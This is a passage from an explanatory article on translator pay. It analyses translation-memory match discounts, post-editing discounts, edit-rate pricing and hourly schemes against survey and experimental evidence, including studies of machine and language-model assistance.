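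Sánchez-Gijón and colleagues also found that the match score was a poor guide to editing effort unless they accounted for sentence length. Their translators thought matches above 90 percent needed more editing than those in the 80s, probably because the closer matches were in longer sentences. Guyon describes the same problem with exact matches. "Government of Canada" repeated ten times is 30 words, and a single sentence about usernames and passwords is 31. A grid cuts the translator's pay by almost the same amount for each, although the long sentence saves far more work.

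### Old errors in exact matches

An exact match can be wrong because the first translator made a mistake, or because a good translation no longer fits the context. The French sentence "Je l'adore" can mean "I love him" or "I love her". Guyon points out that adding one sentence about a person's gender could require changes throughout the next 25 pages. The software might then insert the wrong pronoun on page 20, even though the sentence and those on either side of it match exactly.

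Some contracts make the translation supplier responsible for such errors. Under the European Commission's *Tender specifications CASC17* (2017), contractors may receive texts already filled with matches from the Commission's translation memories, but they must thoroughly revise the entire translation. Failing to do so is a breach of contract, and the Commission may end the contract if it has reason to believe that nobody revised a text. An agency that accepted such terms but paid its freelancers nothing for exact matches would be promising a check that it paid nobody to do.

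An agency can settle who is responsible for exact matches by locking them so that the translator cannot edit them. A clause on Law Insider, an online collection of contracts, allows exact matches to go unpaid only if the agency marks them clearly, for instance by locking them, and the translator does not have to check them. If the job includes checking them, the agency must pay in proportion to the effort, and the clause gives the usual rate as 5 to 25 percent. Even the top of that range is well below the 45 percent that would have kept hourly earnings level in the 2015 experiment.

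Locking makes sense when the client trusts the translation memory and little else in the document has changed. It saves the translator from unpaid checking, but any error in a locked sentence stays there unless someone else corrects it. A translator who notices that the new text contradicts a locked sentence can only report it.

Translators have the least reason to be diligent when exact matches are unpaid but unlocked. One who reads all 3,000 words in the invented job at 2,461 words an hour works an extra hour and a quarter for no extra money. If Smartcat's software confirms the matches before a translator joins the job, the translator earns nothing for those sentences even after correcting them. Smartcat describes this as a problem and explains how managers can pay for the corrections manually, but a manager has to notice them first.

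Agencies respond to the same incentive. Eiger had decided to revise all its translators' work in full, yet Avery describes looking for ways to avoid spending time on exact matches, because they brought in no revenue.

People miss errors in exact matches even when no discount is involved. Ford (2016), in *Can you trust a TM?*, gave students and professionals a text of 14 sentences and a translation memory in which five of the exact matches were wrong. Ford made the errors by altering the stored English and leaving the translations alone, so that "are automatically updated" was paired with a translation meaning "are not automatically updated". Ford found that 60 percent of the students but only 40 percent of the professionals spotted and corrected the errors. On fuzzy matches, where the software shows what has changed, 76 percent of the professionals made the right corrections.

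The comparison between students and professionals is weak. The professionals worked in pairs, had first used a translation memory the day before, and all translated into Arabic, while the students translated into many languages. Some of the professionals also told Ford that quality didn't matter because the files would be deleted after the training course. Some claimed to have seen the errors and left them in, which Ford could not verify.

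An earlier experiment by Lynne Bowker, which Ford summarises, compared three groups of students. Those with a translation memory worked faster than those without one, but the group whose memory contained errors missed some of them and produced worse translations. The multitasking argument predicts that people miss more errors when exact matches are unpaid, but neither experiment varied pay, so neither can show how many more. The results suggest that people would miss many errors even if they were paid the full rate for exact matches, because an exact match looks finished.

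### Who gets the savings

Clients have a reasonable case for paying less. In the button example from McKay's *Translation memory discounts* (2008), a client can argue that changing "green" to "red" is one word of translation, not four. The client has also already paid for the stored sentence, and without a discount, a lightly updated manual would cost as much to translate as a new one. Agencies add that their own budgets depend on what the client pays. The Law Insider clause lets the agency apply the client's discount to the translator's fee rather than absorb it.

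Translators reply, in McKay's account, that reading the sentence, finding the difference and changing it may take as long as typing a new translation. The 2015 timings suggest that this is often true of weaker matches and much less often of close ones. According to Garcia, translators particularly resented price cuts on matches they had not written, because other people's translations took longer to check. Discounts on their own earlier work can also seem unfair, since each job a translator adds to the client's translation memory may lower the fee for the next.

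The buyers' case also depends on what sharing the savings means. If an agency paid 45 percent for exact matches and translators worked at the speeds in the 2015 experiment, they would earn the same per hour as on new text, and the buyer would keep the whole saving. Translators would get a share only if the rate were higher. Smartcat's default rates are below the break-even rate in every discounted band, so at those speeds the buyer would get more than the technology saved, and the difference would come out of the translators' hourly earnings.

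In interviews published in Turkish in 2019, thirteen professional translators disagreed about both translation memories and clients' requests for discounts. McKay lists three policies a translator could adopt: no discount, a discount only for exact matches and repeated sentences, or a sliding scale. The second puts the whole pay cut on the sentences where a buyer is least able to tell whether the translator has checked them, though it may look like a fair compromise because exact matches save the most time.

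## Discounted per-word rates for post-editing

Under a match grid, translators earn the full rate for sentences with no match in the translation memory. Machine translation can draft those sentences, and agencies that use it want a discount on them. The drafts have no match score, so agencies usually take a flat percentage off the translator's normal rate for every machine-translated word. *In search of a fair MTPE pricing model* (Sakamoto and Bawa Mason, 2024) puts the typical discount at 25 to 40 percent.

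### Rates in Belgium and Switzerland

For *Lost in compensation*, Girletti and Lefer (2025) surveyed 176 freelancers in Belgium and 194 in Switzerland, mostly in 2024. The freelancers said which pricing method they considered most suitable for each service, then described how up to three agencies and three direct clients actually paid them.

| Service and country | Method freelancers preferred most | Methods agencies used most |
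|---|---|---|
| Translation, Belgium | Word (49%) | Word (83%) |
| Translation, Switzerland | Line (40%) | Word (31%), line (30%) |
| Revision, Belgium | Hour (79%) | Word (47%), hour (45%) |
| Revision, Switzerland | Hour (87%) | Hour (61%) |
| Post-editing, Belgium | Hour (73%) | Word (80%) |
| Post-editing, Switzerland | Hour (81%) | Word (39%), hour (36%) |

Freelancers preferred hourly pay for post-editing because it adjusts to the quality of the machine's draft. Direct clients in Switzerland paid for post-editing by the hour in 44 of 62 cases, at an average of 94 francs an hour, slightly more than freelancers charged them for revising human translations. Belgian freelancers, however, get most of their post-editing from agencies, which usually pay by the word.

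Those Belgian agencies paid an average of €0.10 a word for translation, €0.06 for post-editing (40 percent less) and €0.03 for revision. The translation rate was also about €0.10 in a 2018 survey by the Belgian translators' association, so inflation has reduced its value.

The 40 percent figure is the gap between two averages, one from 90 freelancers and the other from 40, and it may not be the discount that any particular translator accepted. Freelancers who post-edit for agencies might have had lower rates to begin with. The averages also combine all language pairs, and post-editing rates ranged from €0.04 to €0.10. About two-thirds of the respondents belonged to a professional association, and earlier surveys suggest that members charge more than other translators.

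Many agencies apply match discounts as well. Belgian freelancers reported them in 72 percent of cases for translation and 81 percent for post-editing. In the invented 10,000-word job used earlier, the translator earned €610 after match discounts, including €400 for 4,000 new words. If a machine drafts the new words and the agency takes 40 percent off them, the total falls to €450. If the agency bases the whole grid on the post-editing rate, the total is €366.

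### The break-even rule

Whether a discount leaves translators worse off depends on how much faster they can post-edit than translate. Suppose a translator normally earns *r* per word and translates *v* words an hour. For post-editing, the agency offers a discount *d*, and the translator works faster by a proportion *s*. Hourly earnings are then:

- Translating: *r × v*
- Post-editing: *r(1 − d) × v(1 + s)*

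The two are equal when *(1 − d)(1 + s) = 1*, which gives the break-even rule:

**1 + s = 1 ÷ (1 − d)**

At a 40 percent discount, a translator has to work about 67 percent faster to earn the same amount per hour, because 1 ÷ 0.6 is about 1.67. A 25 percent discount requires 33 percent more speed, and a 50 percent discount requires twice the speed. A translator who works only 40 percent faster at a 40 percent discount loses 16 percent of their hourly earnings. The rule is simpler in terms of time, because the translator breaks even when the discount equals the share of time saved.

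The speed a translator needs to keep the same hourly income at a discounted rate depends partly on unpaid time. Suppose a translator charges €300 for 3,000 words, spending six hours on the translation and one on instructions, queries and the invoice. That comes to about €43 an hour. At 40 percent off, the translator earns €180 and can spend no more than 4.2 hours on the whole job to match that hourly income. The instructions, queries and invoice still take an hour, which leaves 3.2 hours for the post-editing. The translator must therefore work 88 percent faster on the text itself.

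The rule assumes that the translator could otherwise have translated the text at the full rate. A freelancer with no other work that week may accept less, because the alternative is earning nothing.

### How agencies set the discount

Agencies often choose a discount before anyone has evaluated the machine's output. In September 2022, Sakamoto and Bawa Mason held a discussion with managers from eight agencies, most of them small or medium-sized. The managers wanted to know what other companies were doing, and one admitted to "plenty of doubts". All six who answered a questionnaire beforehand used per-word rates. One manager wanted a discount that was fair for the effort, but said the effort depended on the machine's draft. Agencies with in-house translators can ask them to try a sample. Sakamoto and Bawa Mason say agencies that rely on freelancers cannot do this, though they could presumably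 pay a freelancer for the trial.

Some buyers work from a standard daily output. According to Slator's *Post-Editing Machine Translation according to the European Union*, the EU's Translation Centre expected a contractor to translate up to 10 pages a day, fully post-edit up to 15 or lightly post-edit up to 20. If daily pay were the same for each task, that would mean a discount per page of a third for full post-editing and a half for light post-editing.

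Acolad, a translation company, tests each machine translation system before setting a discount for it. Scansani and Mhedhbi (2020), in *How do LSPs compute MT discounts?*, describe the procedure:

1. Software compares the system's output with existing translations of 2,500 sentences. If the result is poor, the company looks for the cause and goes no further.
2. A linguist scores each sentence in a 3,000-word sample from 1 (needs no editing) to 4 (quicker to translate again). Acolad treats these scores like match percentages and uses a confidential formula to turn them into a share of the full rate. It then adds a 5 percent margin, which makes the discount smaller.
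3. Another linguist post-edits a 5,000-word sample for the full translation rate and reports how long it took. Acolad compares the speed with 357 words an hour, based on an industry standard of 2,500 words in a seven-hour day. The share of the full rate is 1 ÷ (1 + the gain in speed), which is the break-even rule.
4. The company averages the shares from the scoring and the timed test, and rounds up. If the results contradict each other or look too high or too low, it repeats the test with a different linguist.

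Scansani and Mhedhbi give results for four systems. The speeds below follow from their formula.

| System | Approximate speed in the timed test | Share of full rate, timed test | Share of full rate, scoring | Final discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion, English–German | 605 words an hour | 59% | 66% | 37% |
| Medical, English–German | 441 | 81% | 80.5% | 19% |
| Medical, German–Italian | 576 | 62% | 63.7% | 37% |
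| Legal, German–Italian | 496 | 72% | 74.2% | 27% |

A single discount for all post-editing would be crude, since one of the two medical systems saved about twice as much time as the other. However, only one person was timed on each system, so some of that difference could be due to the people.

The bigger problem is the assumed translation speed of 357 words an hour. Suppose the linguist who tested the fashion system normally translates 500 words an hour. Post-editing at 605 words an hour would be only 21 percent faster, enough to justify a discount of 17 percent. At Acolad's discount of 37 percent, this linguist's hourly earnings would fall by 24 percent. Acolad did not measure each tester's normal speed because of the time and cost involved. Scansani and Mhedhbi accept that an average discount is also bad for less productive post-editors, and point out that match discounts have the same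 drawback.

Finishing the timed test quickly earns the tester more per hour that day but leads to a larger discount on later work, some of which the tester may do. In the procedure that Scansani and Mhedhbi describe, nobody counts the errors left in the finished sample. A tester who skims could therefore lower the rate for everyone who later uses the system, including people who check every sentence.

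MultiLingual's *Post-editing MT* describes an experiment in which another company, Translated, let translators choose between translating a 1,000-word job from scratch at full price and correcting a machine draft for the price of a set number of words. The company first offered to pay for 500 words, then raised the number until more than 75 percent of translators chose post-editing. For English into French or Italian, this happened at about 730 words, a discount of 27 percent. For English into German, it took 1,100 words, so translators wanted 10 percent more to correct the draft than to translate from scratch.

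The translators in this experiment could consider things that a timed test does not measure, such as how tedious the corrections were. But their choices do not show how carefully they planned to work, and someone who intends to skim can accept a lower price. Translated considered the method fair but impractical for everyday use. The experiment is also at least 13 years old, so the German result is weak evidence about today's drafts.

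Translated has since adopted a policy it calls Fair Rate. The company says it measures "time to edit", the time a translator spends on a segment divided by the number of words in it. When better machine translation reduces that time, the company lowers the rate per word, but by less than the break-even rule would allow.

In its example, a translator handles 600 words an hour and earns €24. If better drafts raise her speed to 900 words an hour, she would earn €36 at the old rate per word and €24 at the break-even rate, which is 33 percent lower. Translated would pay her €30, halfway between the two, which would cut her rate per word by 17 percent. If the company always splits the gain this way, doubling a translator's speed would reduce the rate by a quarter, and no increase in speed could reduce it by more than half.

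This is generous compared with a break-even discount, but it shares only future improvements, and the starting rate of €0.04 a word is already low by Belgian standards. Translated also takes its measurements from MateCat, the tool that did not record students' time on sentences they left unchanged. If its own data have the same gap, time spent carefully checking good sentences does not count towards the rate.

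### Speeds from 2019 to 2021

At a 40 percent discount, translators need to work 67 percent faster to earn the same per hour, and Terribile found that post-editing at TranslateMedia was on average 66 percent faster than human translation. The two figures match by coincidence, since the discount comes from Belgian agencies and the speeds from a company that used freelancers around the world. Terribile's data cover 90 million words from January 2019 to June 2021, of which linguists post-edited about 24 million. Most of the texts were marketing.

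Some language pairs differed widely from the average. Post-editing was 130 percent faster than translating from scratch for French into English, but 7 percent slower for English into Swedish. At a 40 percent discount, hourly earnings would rise by 38 percent for the French-to-English translators and fall by 44 percent for the English-to-Swedish translators.

Even the averages for single language pairs can mislead. The French–English figure is based on only 88 post-editing jobs. From English into Polish, post-editing was 18 percent faster than translation on average, but a few extreme speeds produced that gain, including one of 9,721 words an hour that Terribile considers impossible. In the other 89 percent of jobs, post-editing was slightly slower.

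Terribile also reports the range of speeds for the middle half of jobs, which extreme values hardly affect. The table converts these speeds into hourly earnings at the average Belgian agency rates of €0.10 a word for translation and €0.06 for post-editing.

| Language pair | Translation, words an hour | Post-editing, words an hour | Earnings from translation | Earnings from post-editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
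| English–French | 320–680 | 800–1,610 | €32–68 | €48–97 |
| French–English | 270–710 | 740–1,150 | €27–71 | €44–69 |
| English–Dutch | 440–1,010 | 680–1,740 | €44–101 | €41–104 |
| English–Polish | 270–870 | 290–860 | €27–87 | €17–52 |
| English–Swedish | 780–2,080 | 550–2,070 | €78–208 | €33–124 |
| All 11 pairs | 330–820 | 530–1,440 | €33–82 | €32–86 |

Across all language pairs combined, a 40 percent discount would have left earnings almost unchanged, but English–French translators would have earned more and translators into Polish or Swedish would have earned less. An agency that applies this discount to every language therefore overpays some translators for their time and underpays others.

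The earnings in the table are only illustrations. They are all too high, because Terribile's speeds leave out longer pauses. Terribile's data also don't include the most common language pairs among the Belgian freelancers, Dutch into French and French into Dutch.

The speed gains may also be overstated. TranslateMedia chose which jobs were suitable for post-editing, and these were typically well-structured and often repetitive texts. Some of the 66 percent gain may therefore come from the texts being easier. If an agency sent all its work for post-editing at the same discount, the average gain would probably be smaller.

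### Speeds with large language models

Most of this work predates translation by large language models. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators online to translate short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, and randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of 13 language models. Those working alone took 601 seconds per task on average, while those with a model took 414, or 31 percent less time. If their per-word rate had been discounted by 40 percent, translators using a model would have earned 13 percent less per hour than those working alone at the full rate.

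Random assignment makes this experiment a better test of whether machine help saves time than Terribile's records, but the average combines strong models with much weaker ones. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model reduced the time per task by a further 12 percent. The best model tested was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now well out of date, so current models might save more.

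Stronger models helped slower translators more. Among those who had taken longer than the median on an initial task without AI, a tenfold increase in computing power cut working time by 21 percent, compared with 5 percent for the faster group. Merali describes the slower group as less skilled, although the split was based only on speed. A uniform discount would be hardest on translators who were already fast, because they have less time to save.

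The choice of model also mattered in a small literary experiment. In *Extending CREAMT*, Castaldo, Castilho and colleagues (2025) had four translators work from English into Italian on passages from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*. Each translated one passage from scratch and post-edited three others, each drafted by a different model. Translating took 116 minutes in total, correcting GPT-4's drafts took 64 and correcting GPT-3.5's took 120. At a 40 percent discount on the per-word rate, the translators would have earned 8 percent more per hour with GPT-4 than by translating from scratch, and 42 percent less with GPT-3.5. These figures are rough, because the study covered only four people and one novel. The software also let translators read the text before the clock started, so the times may leave out some of their reading.

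Translators' accounts from this year are mixed. In *Poll* (2026), a discussion on the translators' website ProZ.com, one translator reported sometimes managing only 400 to 700 words an hour when post-editing texts from an unfamiliar field. Another said that even fairly good drafts could slow her down because the work was so dull. A few forum posts cannot establish a typical speed, but they suggest that a good draft does not help every translator.

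Agencies are now adding a stage of automatic editing before a person sees the text. In *AI Post-Editing in Production*, Nunziatini and Speroni (2026) evaluate a system at Welocalize that uses a language model and style guides to improve machine translations. They tested it in ten languages and had 60 professional translators assess samples of the output. If such systems remove most of the easy errors, post-editors will make fewer corrections and agencies will have grounds for larger discounts.

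Discounts can only go so far, because a post-editor still has to read. Terribile cites average reading speeds of 200 to 330 words a minute. At those speeds, someone reading both the original and the draft would get through 6,000 to 9,900 words an hour without changing anything, and Terribile expects people looking for errors to read more slowly. With a nearly perfect draft, almost all the work would be checking, and the per-word rate would have to cover that.

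### What a fixed price per word rewards

Once a post-editor has accepted a job at a fixed price, extra checking earns nothing, so the multitasking argument applies. Post-editing gives people more chances to cut corners than translation does, because a post-editor can approve whatever sounds right without reading the original, which a translator has to read. A post-editor who reads only the draft could miss that the machine dropped "not" from a warning, since the sentence may still read well.

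Consider a translator who earns €50 an hour by translating 500 words at €0.10. A 1,000-word post-editing job at €0.06 pays €60, so to earn the same per hour the translator has to finish in 72 minutes. With a decent draft, the time might go like this:

- Reading the draft and correcting the obvious faults takes 40 minutes.
- Comparing every sentence with the original takes 12 minutes.
- Looking up five terms takes 10 minutes.
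- Reading the finished text again takes 8 minutes.

The job takes 70 minutes in total, so the translator earns about €51 an hour. If the draft is worse and the obvious faults take 55 minutes to fix, the job takes 85 minutes and pays €42 an hour. The translator can cut that to 67 minutes and earn €54 an hour by skipping the term searches and the second reading. The worst drafts therefore create the most pressure to skip checks, although they are the most likely to contain errors.

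The checks would be unpaid at the full rate too, but the discount reduces the time the translator can spend before earning less than they would from ordinary translation. At €0.08 a word, they could spend 96 minutes on the same job, enough to do all the checks even on the bad draft.

One manager told Sakamoto and Bawa Mason that translators who are paid for speed "don't research any more" when the machine produces an unfamiliar term. Another said that most clients want machine translation but still expect perfection. Sakamoto and Bawa Mason compare this with what the management scholar Kerr called the folly of rewarding one thing while hoping for another. Their evidence comes from managers, however, and they did not interview translators or examine any translations.

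Working faster does not have to lower quality. In Merali's experiment, translators who used AI averaged 4.7 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for those who worked without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Three other professional translators graded the work. But participants were paid $10 for the whole set of tasks, plus a $2 bonus for each task that scored at least 6. An agency that pays only by the word offers no such bonus, so the experiment does not show what happens under ordinary post-editing rates.

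A second linguist might catch errors that a hurried post-editor missed. TranslateMedia's revisers worked 38 percent faster on post-edited texts than on human translations, but that does not prove they were careless. They were paid the same rate for both, so pay gave them no extra reason to rush the post-edited texts, and with both kinds of text, revisers tended to work faster when they made fewer changes.

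Revisers were faster on post-edited texts in only eight of the 11 language pairs, and some of the recorded speeds are doubtful. The English–Danish records include speeds of more than 19,800 words an hour, too fast for anyone to have read even the translation. To find out whether revisers take less care over post-edited texts, an agency could plant the same errors in both kinds of text and count how many the revisers find.

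## Paying post-editors by their edits or by the hour

Some agencies pay post-editors by how much of the draft they change, instead of discounting the price per word. Many freelancers would rather charge by the hour.

### How edits become a price

Edit-based pay often uses translation edit rate, or TER, which researchers designed for scoring machine translation systems. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, defined it as the smallest number of edits that turns the machine's text into a reference translation, divided by the length of the reference:

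**TER = edits ÷ words in the reference text**

Inserting, deleting or replacing a word counts as one edit. Moving a group of words also counts as one edit, regardless of the group's length or how far it moves. Punctuation marks count as words. When an agency uses TER to set pay, the reference is the post-editor's own corrected text.

A machine draft reads "Always the pump switch off after opening the lid." The post-editor checks the original and changes this to "Always switch the pump off before opening the lid." Moving "switch" is one edit and replacing "after" is another. The corrected sentence has nine words and a full stop, so its TER is 2 ÷ 10, or 20 percent.

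The agency then looks up the result in a grid, much as it does with match scores. *What the Harm?* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2024) uses a published grid and reports that it is similar to those of other large translation companies. The last column applies the grid to a full rate of €0.09 a word, the paper's figure for English into Italian.

| TER | Share of the full rate | Price per word |
|---|---|---|
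| 0% | 30% | €0.027 |
| Up to 10% | 35% | €0.0315 |
| Over 10%, up to 20% | 40% | €0.036 |
| Over 20%, up to 25% | 50% | €0.045 |
| Over 25%, up to 30% | 70% | €0.063 |
| Over 30%, up to 40% | 90% | €0.081 |
| Over 40% | 100% | €0.09 |

The pay also depends on whether the agency applies the grid to each sentence or to the whole job. In a 1,000-word job, half of the words might be in sentences that needed no change and half in sentences with a TER of 40 percent. The whole job then has a TER of 20 percent and pays €36. If the agency prices each sentence separately, the unchanged half pays €13.50 and the other half €40.50, for a total of €54.

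### Needless edits and unpaid reading

Edit-based pay has an advantage over a fixed price per word because the agency pays more to fix a bad draft. It can also reward a post-editor for finding an error. Someone who fixed the word order in the pump sentence without checking the original would leave the dangerous "after" in place and score 10 percent instead of 20. If the agency priced that sentence separately, the careful correction would earn about 4 cents more.

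A post-editor would earn more for a needless rewrite. "Make sure that the pump is off before opening the lid" is no more accurate than the first correction, but it takes five edits and has a TER of 42 percent. This would raise the price of the sentence from about 32 cents to 81 cents.

Over a whole job, the edges of the pay bands matter most. Suppose a post-editor has made 180 edits in a 1,000-word text, which pays €36. The post-editor then spends ten minutes or more comparing the whole text with the original again and finds three wrong words. Correcting them raises the TER from 18 to 18.3 percent, and the job still pays €36. Replacing 25 good words with synonyms instead would raise the TER to 20.5 percent and the pay to €45.

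A post-editor who reads a sentence carefully and leaves it unchanged earns the lowest price in the grid, about 40 cents for a 15-word sentence. To earn €40 an hour, the post-editor can spend at most 36 seconds on it, enough to read it carefully but not to look up a term. Some scales pay less. The one Girletti and Lefer gave their students paid €0.01 a word for unchanged text, enough for about 14 seconds at the same hourly earnings. If the agency prices the job as a whole, each unchanged sentence also lowers the TER and may reduce the price of all the others.

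Snover and colleagues saw that the measure depended on the annotators' incentives. They coached their annotators to make as few edits as possible, because people without that goal might copy in an existing translation. They also kept the length of the annotators' own texts out of the calculation, in case "crafty annotators" wrote long sentences to lower the score. Edit-based pay reverses the incentive, because a higher score earns the post-editor more.

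GALA, a trade association for the translation industry, calls paying post-editors by their edits a conflict of interest, because the purpose of post-editing is to leave alone whatever is good enough. Terribile, in a summary for the Chartered Institute of Linguists, asks translation companies not to pay by edit distance, partly because it may encourage deliberate over-editing. These are predictions, and neither source measures how often post-editors make unnecessary changes. Professional pride, the hope of repeat work and the effort of making extra changes might restrain them.

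Some over-editing would happen under any pay scheme. Savoldi and colleagues told their participants to make only essential corrections, and paid the professionals they hired the same amount however much they changed. Some of the changes were still matters of preference. An agency therefore cannot tell from a high edit count whether the draft was bad, the post-editor was fussy, or the post-editor wanted more money.

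### Whether edits predict time

The number of edits is a poor guide to how long the work took, which makes edit-based pay harder to defend. RWS, a large translation company, points out in its article *Edit distance* that a better draft mainly saves typing.

Terribile compared the amount of editing with working speed in 12,641 post-editing jobs at TranslateMedia. People tended to work more slowly when they edited more (a correlation of −0.37). Of two jobs picked at random, the one with more editing would be the slower one about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if editing and speed were unrelated.

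That figure covers only changes to the machine's output. When Terribile included edits to translation-memory matches and repeated sentences, the correlation weakened to −0.19, or about 60 percent in the same comparison. From English into Polish, jobs with more editing were very slightly faster. Terribile classes the first correlation as moderate and the second as weak, and concludes that neither supports using edit distance to set pay.

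The records may understate the relationship somewhat. Translators at TranslateMedia could not edit exact matches, which Terribile thinks may have weakened the second correlation. Some of the recorded speeds were also wrong, and random errors generally make a correlation look weaker. On the other hand, the software deleted long pauses, so the recorded times omit some of the time spent on research, which edit counts also miss.

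Earlier studies disagree about how closely edits are related to speed. According to Terribile, two studies of older machine translation systems found a close relationship, while two that included neural systems found a weak or moderate one. In *The Trials and Tribulations of Predicting Machine Translation Post-Editing Productivity*, Marg reports a strong correlation in timed tests at Welocalize, where conditions were more uniform than in ordinary jobs. Marg called the finding an initial one and planned to check it sentence by sentence.

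Marg also gives an example of how the count can mislead. In a two-word German phrase, the post-editor corrected an outdated spelling by replacing two letters with one, and the software counted two edits. In a ten-word sentence, the post-editor changed a three-digit number to a two-digit number to match the original, and the software counted three edits. The correction to the number amounted to only about 3 percent of the text, but a wrong number is harder to spot than a wrong spelling and does more harm if it stays in.

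### The same job priced by words and by edits

Savoldi and colleagues tested whether machine translations about women take more work to correct than those about men. English often leaves a person's gender open where Italian, Spanish and German have to specify it, and Google Translate usually chose the masculine. Eighty-eight people corrected its drafts. Each draft went to two people, one who made the person in it a woman and one who made the person a man.

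This design helps compare pay schemes because the two versions start from almost the same words but need different amounts of correction. The researchers calculated what the work would cost for English into Italian, using averages from three sets of 250 sentences that professionals had corrected. The times and hourly earnings below follow from their results.

| | Feminine version | Masculine version |
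|---|---|---|
| Words in the original | 5,629 | 5,629 |
| TER | 10.92% | 4.60% |
| Recorded time | 163 minutes | 92 minutes |
| Price by edits | €202.63 | €177.30 |
| Price by words | €177.30 | €177.30 |
| Earnings per recorded hour, by edits | €75 | €116 |
| Earnings per recorded hour, by words | €65 | €116 |

Under a price per word, the post-editor does the extra work on the feminine version without extra pay, but if the price is based on edits, the client pays €25.33 more. Savoldi and colleagues point out that either the post-editor or the client bears the cost of the machine's bias. They also suggest that post-editors who feel underpaid might make too few corrections, but they did not test this.

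Edit-based pay made up for only a small part of the difference. The feminine version needed more than twice as many edits but paid only 14 percent more, so hourly earnings were still much lower. It paid more only because the feminine version's TER of 10.92 percent was just over the 10 percent line where the higher pay band began. With one edit fewer per 100 words, both versions would have paid the same.

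The gap in time is probably smaller than it looks. The participants worked in MateCat, and any sentence they left unchanged counted as taking no time. On average, they left about 180 of the 250 sentences unchanged in the masculine version and 46 in the feminine one. If reading each unchanged sentence took ten seconds, the feminine version would have taken 40 percent longer than the masculine one, instead of 78 percent.

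High-school students corrected one of the same sets, and their results show another problem with counting edits. Their masculine version had a TER of only 1.79 percent, compared with 5.47 percent for the professionals, although both groups received drafts of equal quality. The students mostly corrected words that showed gender and left other faults alone, such as an awkward Italian word for "overseeing". An agency that looked only at the edits might have concluded that the students had received a better draft.

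### What an hourly rate pays for

An hourly rate pays for work that doesn't change the text, such as reading a good sentence or looking up a term that turns out to be right. But the buyer pays a slow post-editor more than a fast one for the same result. An honest post-editor who gets faster with experience earns less on each job unless the hourly rate goes up.

Savoldi and colleagues avoided this problem in their study. They paid the professionals they hired for a 50-minute online session, and everyone had to stay until the end, so nobody could gain by rushing or stretching out the work. An agency could do the same only if it hired people for fixed shifts, but most freelancers take on one text at a time.

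Hourly pay also makes it hard to quote a price in advance. In Terribile's data, the middle half of post-editing jobs took between 42 minutes and an hour and 53 minutes per 1,000 words. At €40 an hour, a 1,000-word text would cost between €28 and €75 at those speeds, and a quarter of jobs would cost more than €75. Translation from scratch was even less predictable, with the middle half of jobs spanning a range of 1.82 hours per 1,000 words, compared with 1.19 hours for post-editing.

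Edit-based pay has the same drawback, because nobody knows the number of edits until the work is finished. According to Girletti and Lefer, some companies quote a minimum and a maximum price, then calculate the exact price from the edits afterwards. A similar range would work for hourly pay, but the post-editor would be unpaid for any hours above the maximum.

In a 2016 article for the American Translators Association, Jost Zetzsche argued that translators should quote by the project or by time, as lawyers and electricians do. He had once thought edit distance was probably the most transparent way to pay for post-editing. But translation programs had started to offer fragments from several machine translation systems, use them to repair old matches, and change their suggestions as the translator typed. As a result, there was often no longer a single draft to compare with the finished text,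 which is how edit distance is measured.

### Who keeps the clock

Paying by the hour requires a record of the hours. A freelancer can report them, which means the agency has to trust the invoice, or software can record them. GALA considers time per sentence the ideal measure of productivity in theory, but asks whether it should include pauses and research, and how much the tracking intrudes on the people doing the work. It suggests that these problems partly explain why few translation programs track time.

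Hourly pay can lose its main advantage, depending on which time is recorded. An agency that paid by MateCat's log, for example, would pay nothing for time spent reading sentences that need no edits. Post-editors could get paid for that time by changing a single comma, so they would have almost as much reason to make needless edits as they do under edit-based pay.

A log that deletes idle time, as TranslateMedia's did, can leave out research done outside the translation window. If the company had used those records to set pay, a post-editor who spent ten minutes reading about a medical device would have earned nothing for that time unless they kept returning to the window to press a key.

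### Hourly pay with an expected speed

Agencies that pay by the hour often assume a working speed. If an agency pays €40 an hour and expects 1,000 words an hour, it will allow three hours for a 3,000-word job and pay €120, which is the same as €0.04 a word. A post-editor who takes a fourth hour to check the text properly gets no more money, so their hourly earnings fall to €30.

Translators sometimes make this conversion themselves. Girletti and Lefer describe a method from RWS's blog in which the post-editor works on a long project for an hour, then divides their usual hourly rate by the number of words they finished. Someone who charges €45 an hour and finishes 750 words would charge €0.06 a word for the rest. The rate is usefully based on the post-editor's own speed on the actual text. But from the second hour it is an ordinary piece rate, with the usual reason to hurry. The post-editor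 also has a reason to work slowly in the first hour.

Unbabel, a Portuguese company that used freelance editors to correct machine translations, promised to pay them for their time, but an algorithm recalculated each editor's hourly rate every day from the speed and quality of the previous day's work. Editors had to finish an email of 200 to 300 words within roughly five minutes to reach the higher rates. That is about 2,400 to 3,600 words an hour, far above the typical speeds in Terribile's data, though emails may well be easier to edit than marketing texts.

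*Why hasn't my hourly rate increased?*, a help page for Unbabel's editors, gave the highest rate as $18 an hour. It said that editors stuck at $10 or less were probably slower than the others and should try to speed up. At the suggested speed, $18 an hour comes to between 0.5 and 0.75 cents a word, while an editor on $10 an hour who managed 1,000 words an hour would earn 1 cent a word. Slow editors therefore earned more for the same email but less per hour. This gave editors a weaker incentive to work fast than a true piece rate, under which working three times as fast would earn three times as much.

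Speed also affected pay sooner than quality did. An editor on the top rate who spent two extra minutes checking each email would still be paid for those minutes, but the slower pace could reduce the next day's rate. Unbabel evaluated each editor's quality only every few months, using tasks from any time since the last evaluation. An editor who skimmed therefore risked a lower rate only later, and only if the evaluation included a careless task.

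Unbabel did not pay editors for idle time or the time between tasks. When an editor accepted a task, a pop-up box might estimate the earnings, but the company did not guarantee that amount because payment depended on the time taken. It also told editors not to stretch tasks out artificially.

These rules describe how Unbabel used to pay and may no longer apply. TransPerfect (2025), a larger translation company, announced in August 2025 that it had bought Unbabel. Essential Business' *Portuguese unicorn Unbabel declares bankruptcy but got €13.3 million from recovery funds* reports that a court has since declared Unbabel insolvent, following a filing in February 2026.

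### Three pay schemes in one classroom

Girletti and Lefer's exercise with 20 master's students allows a comparison of words, time and edits on the same work. The students corrected two machine translations from English into French. The 196-word product description, for an indoor garden kit, needed full post-editing, while a 234-word set of instructions for an electric kettle needed only light post-editing.

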